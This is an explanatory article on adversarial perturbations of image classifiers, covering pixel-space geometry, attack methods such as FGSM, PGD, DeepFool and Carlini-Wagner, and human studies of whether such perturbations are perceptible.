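# Imperceptible adversarial perturbations of image classifiers and the number of adversarial directions per image

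## Images as points and classifiers as divisions of pixel space

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a correctly classified image, chosen to make a trained classifier mislabel it. The change can be too small for a person to notice, and the classifier can still be highly confident in the wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classification. Researchers have since studied it as a security problem and as evidence about what networks learn. A single image usually has many such perturbations, in different directions. The number depends on what counts as a direction, and defensible answers range from one to infinity. "Direction" is meant geometrically here, with each image treated as a point.

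### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a collection of small colour pictures, each stored as 3,072 bytes: 1,024 red values, one for each pixel of a 32 by 32 grid, then 1,024 green and 1,024 blue. Each byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1 and the smallest step an ordinary image file can record is 1/255.

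Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. In the same way, the 3,072 numbers that make up an image specify a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, called pixel space. Each coordinate is one colour value of one pixel. Nobody can picture this space, but the usual formulas for length and angle still apply. Valid images fill a cube with sides of length 1, because each colour value must lie between 0 (no intensity) and 1 (full intensity). The distance between two images doesn't depend on how their pixels are arranged, as long as both use the same arrangement. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way would turn them into noise but leave the distance between them unchanged.

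Most of the measurements come from three collections of labelled images:

- MNIST, from LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in grey, 28 by 28 pixels (784 coordinates).
- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, among them cat, dog, ship and truck (3,072 coordinates).
- ImageNet, in the version that *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly take them in at 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 coordinates).

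### Scores, confidences and regions

A classifier is a function that takes a point of pixel space and returns one number per class. These numbers are the class scores, or logits, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. To turn scores into confidences that add up to 1, networks apply a function named softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

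pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ))

where zᵢ is the score of class i and m is the number of classes. Scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck give confidences of about 88 per cent, 12 per cent and less than 1 per cent. Only the gaps between scores matter: a lead of 2 makes one class about 7.4 times as probable as the other, whatever the two scores are. For a confidence of 95 per cent, the top score has to lead every other by at least 2.9. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that standard models, which have trained only on unmodified images, often reach 95 per cent or more on CIFAR-10 test images. For robust networks the figure is 60 to 70 per cent on the images they get right.

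The classifier gives every point in pixel space a label, so it divides the whole space among its classes, including the large parts that look like static to a person. The decision region of a class is the set of points that receive its label. The decision boundary separates these regions. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) define a point as being on the boundary if, within any distance of it, however small, there are two points with different labels. At such a point, the top two class scores are equal.

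That equality is a single equation, which normally removes one dimension. The boundary is therefore a curve in two dimensions and a surface in three, and it has 3,071 dimensions in the pixel space of CIFAR-10. At a point on a smooth piece of the boundary, 3,071 mutually perpendicular directions run along it and one crosses it at a right angle. Burfitt and colleagues state that the boundary has this form with probability 1 for a two-class network with smooth activation functions, trained by gradient descent from random starting weights. With more classes, the boundary has one piece for each pair of classes whose regions touch.

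*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes slightly more broadly, as all points where their scores are equal. This includes points where cat and dog tie but truck scores higher than both, and crossing the boundary there doesn't change the label. Adversarial perturbations involve only the parts of the boundary where the tied classes are also the top two.

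### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation is itself a list of numbers, one change for each coordinate, so it has a length. Two ways of measuring that length dominate the literature. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. Both belong to the family

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

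with p = 2 for the first, while the second is the limit as p grows. An experimenter fixes a perturbation budget, written ε, and allows only perturbations whose norm is at most ε. Under ℓ2 the allowed points form a ball around the image. Under ℓ∞ they form a small cube, in which every value may move by up to ε at once. The most common choice for CIFAR-10, according to Salvatore and colleagues, is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or eight steps of the 255 between black and full intensity.

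The same change can look small in the ℓ∞ norm and large in the ℓ2 norm. If all n values move by the same amount a, the ℓ∞ norm is a and the ℓ2 norm is a√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is √3,072, or about 55.4, so moving every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √n is about 388 and the length is about 12.2. This is seven times as long because the larger image has 49 times as many values, and the length grows with the square root of that number. Dividing an ℓ2 length by √n gives the root-mean-square change per value. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compare images of different resolutions using the square of this quantity, ε²/n, where ε is the ℓ2 length.

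| Image | Coordinates | ℓ2 length if every value moves by 8/255 | Root-mean-square change at ℓ2 length 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.88 | 2.28/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 1.74 | 1.15/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.16/255 |

An ℓ2 figure therefore means little without the image size. On CIFAR-10, a length of 0.25 spread evenly is about one step per value. On a 224 by 224 image it is about a sixth of a step, and saving the image in an ordinary file would round the change away entirely. An ℓ2 budget also allows the whole 0.25 to go into a single value, which would then move by 64 of its 255 steps, eight times what the usual ℓ∞ budget permits.

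Salvatore and colleagues note that two points drawn at random from the CIFAR-10 cube have an expected squared distance of n/6, or 512, which puts them about 22.6 apart. A perturbation of length 1.74 is a thirteenth of that distance, and one of length 0.25 is about a ninetieth. Per-value changes much smaller than 8/255 can also be enough to cause errors. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. They also caution that no such norm perfectly measures what looks similar to a person, which has to be determined by experiments with people.

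### Distance to the boundary, gradients and right angles

In a toy example, a classifier labels images of two grey pixels, with values a and b, as light or dark. Its score for light minus its score for dark is 3a + 4b − 3. The image (0.5, 0.5) has a score difference of 0.5, so the classifier labels it light. The decision boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 3.

The gradient with respect to the input lists how fast a quantity changes as each input value changes. For this score difference it is (3, 4), so raising b has a third more effect than raising a. Training a network also uses gradients, but with respect to the network's weights, which it adjusts to reduce error. Finding an adversarial perturbation leaves the weights fixed and changes the image, and most methods do this by following the input gradient towards a wrong label.

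Boundary distance is how far an image must move in a given direction before its label changes or, if no direction is given, the shortest such distance in any direction. With a flat boundary, the shortest path in ℓ2 is the perpendicular, which *DeepFool* (2015) describes as a projection of the image onto the boundary. The perpendicular runs along the gradient, and its length is the score difference divided by the gradient's length. In the toy case that is 0.5 divided by 5, or 0.1, and the image reaches the boundary at (0.44, 0.42). If only the first pixel may change, the distance is 0.167. If the image moves in the direction (4, −3), it stays parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. The nearest boundary point is different under the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any pixel. Both pixels can then change equally without adding to the distance, and darkening each by about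 0.071 is enough.

In a real network the boundary bends and the gradient differs from point to point, so no such formula gives the exact distance. Researchers instead search for short perturbations that cross the boundary. Each one they find proves that the boundary is at most that far away, but a better search might find a nearer crossing, so most published distances are upper bounds. Higher confidence does not imply a more distant boundary. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary lies further from the images in an adversarially trained model (one trained on images perturbed to fool it) than in a standard model, but standard models tend to have higher confidence.

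Two perturbations are orthogonal, or at right angles, if multiplying them value by value and adding the products gives zero. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) are orthogonal because 12 − 12 = 0. In an image, any perturbation confined to the top half is orthogonal to any perturbation confined to the bottom half. Two perturbations that both change every pixel can also be orthogonal. Brightening the whole image evenly, for instance, is orthogonal to a checkerboard that brightens half the pixels and darkens the other half by the same amount. A space of n dimensions can have at most n mutually orthogonal directions, so no CIFAR-10 image can have more than 3,072 orthogonal adversarial directions.

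### Three definitions of an adversarial example

An adversarial example is the image that results from adding an adversarial perturbation. The literature contains three formal definitions, which Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted out and compared. Write x for the original image, x′ for a perturbed image within the budget, h for the classifier's label and c for the true label. Then x′ is an adversarial example

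- under the prediction-change definition if h(x′) ≠ h(x), so that the label has changed;
- under the corrupted-instance definition if h(x′) ≠ c(x), so that the new label differs from the true label of the original;
- under the error-region definition if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so that the new label is wrong for the perturbed image itself.

Suppose someone alters a handwritten 3 so heavily that it becomes an 8. If the classifier changes its label from 3 to 8, the altered image counts as an adversarial example under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, even though the new label is correct. If the classifier still labels it 3, the label is wrong, but only the error-region definition counts the image as adversarial. The definitions also disagree when the classifier mislabels the original image. A perturbation that corrects the label is then adversarial under the prediction-change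 definition but not under the other two.

Diochnos and colleagues give two conditions that together make the three definitions coincide. If the classifier labels the original image correctly, h(x) equals c(x), so prediction change and corrupted instance are the same test. If the perturbation is too small to change the true label, c(x′) equals c(x), so corrupted instance and error region are the same test.

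A classifier can be robust when measured by prediction changes but fragile when measured by actual mistakes. One example uses strings of random bits and rules that answer yes only if every bit on a certain list is 1. If the learned list has 100 bits and the true list has five, changing the learned rule's answer takes about 50 flips on average. Causing an error takes at most six flips on average, and usually two or three are enough, because setting the missing bits of the true list to 1 makes the right answer yes while the learned rule still gives no. By contrast, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples if they are defined as mistakes, but small changes to images near a genuine border between two classes can still change its prediction.

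The choice of definition matters less for small perturbations of photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues judge the three definitions nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers. Experimenters can meet the first condition by leaving out images the classifier gets wrong, as Paiton and colleagues did with their 100 CIFAR-10 test images. The second condition usually remains an assumption. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that nobody normally has true labels for the perturbed points, so the error-region definition is the hardest to measure, even though it is the closest to what people mean by a mistake.

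### Targeted and untargeted perturbations

An untargeted perturbation succeeds if the classifier gives the image any wrong label, while a targeted one must produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance. In pixel space, the untargeted problem is to find the shortest path out of the image's own decision region, and the targeted problem is to reach the target class's region, which may lie behind others. The untargeted distance is therefore the smallest of the targeted distances across all wrong classes, of which there are nine for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner report targeted results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one drawn at random, because a single figure would not show how much results vary between target classes.

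How serious an untargeted error is depends on the classes. ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog among its 1,000 categories, so the nearest wrong label for a terrier may well be another breed of terrier. Getting the classifier to label the terrier a truck is a targeted task. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted attacks on the same pictures at a range of resolutions. They found that targeted attacks needed modestly more distortion, and that the difference shrank as the number of coordinates grew.

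## How a tiny change produces a confident error

### The first adversarial examples

In computer vision, people usually assume that a small enough change to a picture leaves its class alone, and that a well-trained network will respond accordingly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this by searching for the nearest image with a wrong label. Given an image x and a wrong class t, they wanted the perturbation r that solves

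minimise ‖r‖₂, such that x + r has the label t and all its values lie between 0 and 1.

This is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they turned the condition on the label into a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t).

The loss is low when the network is confident that the image belongs to class t. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that confidence. The number c sets how much the perturbation's length counts, and the researchers adjusted it until they found a short perturbation that still produced the label t. They ran each minimisation with a version of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, that respects limits on the values.

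The search succeeded on every image tested. It made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches, with an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 images. If that figure is a root-mean-square change per pixel value, like the MNIST figures, it equals about 1.7 steps on the 255-step pixel scale. The MNIST classifiers needed larger changes. Networks with hidden layers misclassified every training image at average distortions of 0.058 to 0.086, or 15 to 22 steps. The most resistant linear classifier needed 0.14, but it mislabelled 20 per cent of unmodified test images.

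These networks did well on new images even though an error lay close to every image. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of such low probability that test images almost never fall in them, but that these pockets are everywhere, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated this with a rule that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gives the wrong answer for every rational number. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so random tests would find no errors, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule, and later work found broad, connected regions of error instead of isolated pockets.

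Szegedy and colleagues also calculated upper bounds on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could amplify a change in its input. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. Multiplying them assumes that every layer receives exactly the change it amplifies most, so the large product proves little, although a small one would have ruled out adversarial examples.

### How small changes add up

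Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed nearly the opposite explanation: networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument starts from a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the image's values, w·x. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from raising every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every value that has a negative weight by ε. That perturbation is ε·sign(w), and it raises the score by

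ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The largest change to any one value stays at ε however many values there are, but the effect on the score grows with their number.

Suppose each of the 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image is either 0.02 or −0.02, so their absolute values add up to 61.4. Raising each pixel value by 1/255 where its weight is positive and lowering it by 1/255 where its weight is negative raises the score by 0.24. Changes of 8/255 raise the score by 1.93, of which each pixel value contributes only 0.0006.

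If each value changes by the same eight steps but a coin toss decides the direction, about half the contributions raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The score typically shifts by about 0.035, and the adversarial shift is √3,072, or about 55, times as large. To have the same typical effect, random changes would have to move each value by about 440 steps, but only 255 exist. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the adversarial shift is 388 times as large as the typical random one.

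Random noise can cause far fewer errors than a smaller adversarial perturbation. One of the small MNIST networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested failed on every training image at an average adversarial distortion of 0.058. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused 5 per cent. Training on noisy images gives little protection against adversarial ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network with random changes of ±0.25 to each pixel, its error rate on adversarial images of that size was 86.2 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent when trained without noise.

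Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which they perturbed to fool GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. They changed each value by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, about one step in an ordinary image file. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports confidences of 57.7 per cent for "panda" before the change and 99.3 per cent for "gibbon" after it. Given these figures, panda's score must have led gibbon's by at least 0.3 at first, and gibbon's must have led panda's by at least 4.95 afterwards, so the gap shifted by at least about 5.3. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, that averages about 0.000035 per value.

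Many parts of a deep network are close to weighted sums, though the whole network isn't one. The common activation function ReLU, for example, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose such parts because they make networks easier to train. Near a given image, the input gradient plays the role of the weights w.

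### Methods that spend a fixed budget

The panda perturbation came from the fast gradient sign method, which applies the linear argument directly. With L(x, y) for the loss on image x with true label y, it sets

δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method maximises a linear approximation of the loss over the ℓ∞ cube of size ε, and it needs only one gradient calculation. For a linear two-class model, the result is the most damaging perturbation within that cube. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the error rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. At the same ε, a network with hidden layers mislabelled 89.4 per cent of MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A change of 0.25 is about 64 steps on the 256-level pixel scale and is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this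 was acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits easily.

If the gradient changes along the way, a single large step can go wrong. Projected gradient ascent takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

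xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. (The literature usually calls this projected gradient descent, or PGD, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) The method tries to maximise the loss itself within the budget, not a linear stand-in for it. It usually starts from a random point inside the cube, and an experimenter can restart it many times and keep the worst result.

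The extra steps matter most against models that resist the one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3 per cent of unmodified images correctly. With a budget of 8/255, one gradient-sign step cut its accuracy to 56.1 per cent, seven smaller steps to 50.0 per cent and twenty to 45.8 per cent. Testing only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points.

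### Methods that look for the shortest perturbation

Neither of these methods minimises the perturbation within the budget. To estimate an image's distance from the decision boundary, researchers instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as Szegedy and colleagues did.

*DeepFool* does this by repeatedly treating the boundary as flat. If f is the score difference between two classes, each step is

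r = −f(x)·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²,

which is the perpendicular to that flat boundary. With more classes, the algorithm divides each wrong class's score gap by the length of that gap's gradient and moves towards the class with the smallest result. It then recalculates everything at the new point, stops when the label changes, and finally lengthens the total perturbation by 2 per cent to make sure it ends on the far side.

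For GoogLeNet, *DeepFool*'s perturbations averaged 0.19 per cent of the image's ℓ2 length, while fast gradient sign perturbations averaged 4.7 per cent. This comparison somewhat favours *DeepFool*, because the fast gradient sign method isn't designed to keep the ℓ2 length small and had to use a single ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of images. The L-BFGS search is a fairer comparison, and *DeepFool*'s advantage over it was mostly speed. On one CIFAR-10 network, *DeepFool*'s perturbations were 2.3 per cent of the image's length and took 1.1 seconds per image, while those from L-BFGS were 2.4 per cent and took more than 50 seconds.

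Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty approach and changed what it penalises. For a target class t, their ℓ2 method minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·max(largest other score − score of t, −κ).

The second term falls until class t leads every other class by κ. After that, only the perturbation's length affects the objective. With κ = 0, the method looks for the shortest perturbation that reaches class t, and a larger κ requires a more confident error. The method searches for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. It writes each pixel value as a smooth function whose output stays between 0 and 1, so no step needs correcting.

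On CIFAR-10 this gave average lengths of 0.17 for the easiest wrong class and 0.51 for the hardest. The average on ImageNet was 0.32 for the easiest class they tried. For Inception v3, which takes in 268,203 values, that is the same length as changing about 6,700 of them by one step each and leaving the other 97 per cent alone. Carlini and Wagner also compared methods on this network under the ℓ∞ norm:

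| Method | Any wrong class | Random target class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none found (0%) |
| Iterated gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ∞ version | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

The first number in each cell is the largest change to any pixel value, averaged over the successful attempts, and the percentage is the success rate. A single gradient calculation was enough to push every image over the nearest boundary with a change of about 0.004, which is roughly one step in the pixel values of an image file. The same calculation almost never pushed an image into a class chosen in advance.

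### Why the wrong answer can be confident

A perturbation that barely crosses the decision boundary, such as one from *DeepFool*, leaves the classifier's confidence split almost evenly between the old label and the new one. To produce a confident error, the perturbation must move the image further past the boundary.

Take an image with scores of 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. Suppose that each step of 1/255, applied to every value in a suitable direction, lowers the cat score by 1 and raises the dog score by 1. The softmax function then gives these confidences:

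| Steps of 1/255 | Cat score | Dog score | Confidence in cat | Confidence in dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 95.0% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 72.7% | 26.8% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 26.8% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.7% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 0.7% | 99.2% |

The score gap changes by 2 at every step, including the one that crosses the boundary. Because softmax is exponential in the gap, each step multiplies the odds of dog against cat by about 7.4. At twice the distance to the boundary, the classifier is as confident in dog as it was in cat at the start. If the boundary is one and a half steps away, this takes only three steps.

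Scores in trained networks behave much like this. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 to its adversarial example. The target class's score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, so the network's confidence in that class followed the S-shaped curve in the table. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted all ten class scores for one handwritten 4 as it moved along the gradient-sign direction. The scores formed nearly straight segments, and the wrong predictions became more extreme as the image moved further.

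"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports results for a radial basis function network, whose scores fall with distance from a learned template. The fast gradient sign method still gave it an error rate of 55.4 per cent on MNIST, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on unmodified images. For a tiny change to produce a confident error, the wrong class's score must keep rising beyond the nearby decision boundary.

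The same exponential can prevent a search that relies on confidence from finding a nearby boundary. When the network is very sure of an image, a small change in the scores barely affects the confidences, so their gradient almost vanishes. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, the gradient of one confidence-based objective averaged about a millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example, so they worked with the scores instead. They also tested defensive distillation, a training method that had appeared to stop nearly all attacks. It made the scores about 80 times larger than usual, so the gradient of the confidences often rounded to zero and earlier methods had no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner's score-based method still succeeded on every image. For random target classes on CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose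 only from 0.33 on the undefended network to 0.60 on the distilled one.

### Image size and the steepness of the loss

In any network with a differentiable loss, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, which is the sum of its absolute values, plays the same role as the sum of the absolute weights in the linear argument. An attacker with a small ℓ∞ budget ε can raise the loss by at most about ε times this norm. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) studied how the norm depends on the number of input values, n, in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*.

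In practice, the average weight shrinks as n grows, so the effect grows more slowly than n. Goodfellow and colleagues had it growing in proportion to n because they assumed that the average weight keeps its size. To keep signals at a steady strength from layer to layer, standard methods give a unit with n inputs random starting weights of typical size 1/√n. The absolute values of n such weights add up to about √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient also grows as √n in randomly initialised ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof doesn't cover residual networks, which add shortcuts around layers. By this rule, going from a CIFAR-10 image to a 224 by 224 image multiplies the vulnerability to a given per-value change by seven, where Goodfellow's version would give 49.

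The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, whose weights are no longer random. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. After training, the sum of the absolute gradient values still grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on unmodified images stayed the same. Copied pixels add no information, so a network could average the copies, which would keep that sum constant as the images grew. Ordinary training evidently didn't find that solution. Adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

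As training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images and rose on the test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training data, networks' gradients may move back towards what they were at initialisation. More recently, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that across a range of architectures, including robust ones, the distortion an attack needed for a fixed success rate fell as image resolution increased.

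### Where the linear account is incomplete

Tanay and Griffin objected to the linear argument. Adding pixels increases the shift that a perturbation causes, but it can increase the original score w·x just as much, and then the image is no easier to push over the boundary. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling either classifier on 99 per cent of the digits took about the same change per pixel, roughly 40 steps.

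This is compatible with the √n result because the original score arises differently in the two cases. In the enlarged digits, the image lines up with the weights, so its contributions to the score add up, as the perturbation's do. With random initial weights, the image's contributions mostly cancel, so the score stays about the same size while the adversarial shift grows. Tanay and Griffin also used fairly strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights small), and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty on gradients removes the effect of image size.

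Tanay and Griffin then built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Both classes consist of 100 by 100 images with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A trained linear classifier gives the noise no weight and weighs the right half evenly, so the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary turns the whole right half grey, which a person would also call a borderline case. On MNIST, too, the perturbations that fool linear classifiers are visible, and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet look like fine-grained noise. Linearity and a large number of pixels are therefore not enough to make a perturbation imperceptible, because the weights must also respond strongly to patterns that mean little to people.

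A second difficulty is that networks are only approximately linear, and the approximation gets worse farther from the original image. Salvatore and colleagues note that the linear theory does not easily explain why iterated attacks do better than single-step ones. If the loss were linear throughout the budget, its only maximum would be at the corner of the cube given by the signs of the gradient. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient ascent from many random starting points around the same image and found many separate maxima. The maxima had very similar loss values, but the perturbations leading to them were nearly at right angles to one another. Some pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and the perturbations aligned less with that gradient as the budget grew.

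How much this matters depends on the perturbation budget. At about 1.3 intensity levels per value on CIFAR-10, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly from the average size of its gradients, even against iterated attacks. At the usual budget of eight levels, about six times as large, the one-step method clearly falls short.

Making a network less linear does not necessarily make it safer. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training, which moves the decision boundary further from the image, also makes the boundary flatter. The distance to the boundary depends on how large the gap between the class scores is relative to how steeply the scores change, and a linear score can be steep or shallow. The linear argument explains how thousands of invisible changes to an image add up to a large change in the scores, but not why ordinary training leaves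 the scores so steep in directions that people can't see.

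## What "imperceptible" means when people are tested

Researchers usually call a perturbation imperceptible because its norm is small and a few example pictures look unchanged. The word covers four different claims about someone looking at the perturbed image:

- they can't tell it from the original when both are in front of them;
- they can't tell that it is an altered image when they see it alone;
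- they still name the object correctly;
- the perturbation doesn't influence their judgement at all.

Experiments need to test separately whether people notice a perturbation and whether it affects how they classify the image. A person can notice grain all over a photograph of a cat without doubting that it shows a cat, or miss the change entirely and still be slightly more likely to call the cat a dog.

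### Noticing that an image has changed

In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) showed 35 people pairs of ImageNet photographs for five seconds each and asked whether the two were identical. Each of 80 photographs appeared next to itself, next to an adversarial version from an iterated gradient-sign attack, and next to an adversarial version that changed only the more detailed parts of the picture. People almost always recognised identical pairs, and they noticed the ordinary gradient-sign changes much more often than the changes confined to detailed parts. Both attacks were allowed to change pixels by as much as it took for the classifier to reach 99 per cent confidence in the wrong class, so the results don't show how visible a perturbation of a given size is.

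*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports results by budget, although its perturbations are designed to stop image generators from copying a face, not to fool a classifier. Twenty-six volunteers compared original and perturbed photographs of faces, with 30 pairs at each budget. For each pair, they said which image was perturbed or that both were the same. They identified the perturbed image 35 per cent of the time at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, 60.8 per cent at 8/255 and 88.3 per cent at 16/255.

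The paper treats 35 per cent as chance, because there were three possible answers. But every pair contained a perturbed image, so a volunteer who saw no difference and said so was always wrong. If nobody had seen any difference and everyone had answered honestly, the score would have been close to zero, so some of the 35 per cent may be real detection.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people from the online research platform Prolific 50 bird images, one at a time, and asked whether each was perturbed. The images were ten pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, each shown unmodified and perturbed at ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but they noticed most of those at 4/255 and more than 80 per cent of those at 8/255.

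Detection was easier than it would be in ordinary life, because participants were shown examples of a strong and a weak perturbation before they started and saw each bird five times. Even so, the trial shows that attentive people can often see perturbations of 8/255, the standard benchmark budget. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that such perturbations may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks. The trial used larger pictures than the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10, so extending the result to that dataset is an inference.

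Much smaller perturbations are enough to defeat standard models. On the same bird dataset, an attack at 1/255 cut the accuracy of a standard ResNet50 from 73.7 per cent to 0.15 per cent. The accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet50 fell only from 34.6 to 27.8 per cent at 1/255, but it fell to 4.6 per cent at 8/255. Most of its loss in accuracy therefore came from perturbations that people have a fair chance of seeing.

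However, newer evidence suggests that people miss most of the perturbed images in some attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested perturbations designed to mislead vision-language models, which describe and answer questions about pictures. People looked at 50 images, half of them perturbed, and flagged 27.4 per cent of the perturbed ones at a budget of 8 steps and 42 per cent at 16. They also made more mistakes on clean images at the smaller budget, so part of the 27.4 per cent may be guesswork.

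A second test in the same paper compared four attacks at 16 steps. Ten people each saw 40 images, believed that half were perturbed, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. All 40 were perturbed, so the results rank the attacks but don't give detection rates. People picked 84 per cent of the images from one attack, 54 per cent from another and about 30 per cent from each of the other two. All four attacks had the same budget, so it can't explain the difference.

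Any detection rate also needs to be compared with how often people suspect unaltered images. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) includes this comparison in its definition of imperceptibility. People rate how modified each image looks, and an attack passes if the average rating of its images is within a tolerance, set at 0.2 points, of the average for unmodified images from the same source. The source matters because many ImageNet photographs are old, unevenly lit or low in resolution, and can look odd even when unaltered. The study tested six attacks that have no norm limit in pixel space, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, a kind of image generator. All six attacks failed to meet the definition when rated by the study's 346 participants.

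### What a norm leaves out

Göpfert and colleagues write that methods which minimise a norm produce hard-to-see changes only "accidentally", because a norm takes no account of how people look at a particular image. Some simple changes to 224 by 224 colour images show the problem:

| Change | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by 8/255 | 12.2 | 8/255 | A slightly brighter picture |
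| Every value rises or falls by 8/255 at random | 12.2 | 8/255 | Fine grain, clearest in smooth areas |
| A square of 7 by 7 white pixels turns black | 12.1 | 255/255 | A black speck |
| A sharp vertical edge between black and white moves one pixel sideways | 25.9 | 255/255 | Almost certainly nothing |

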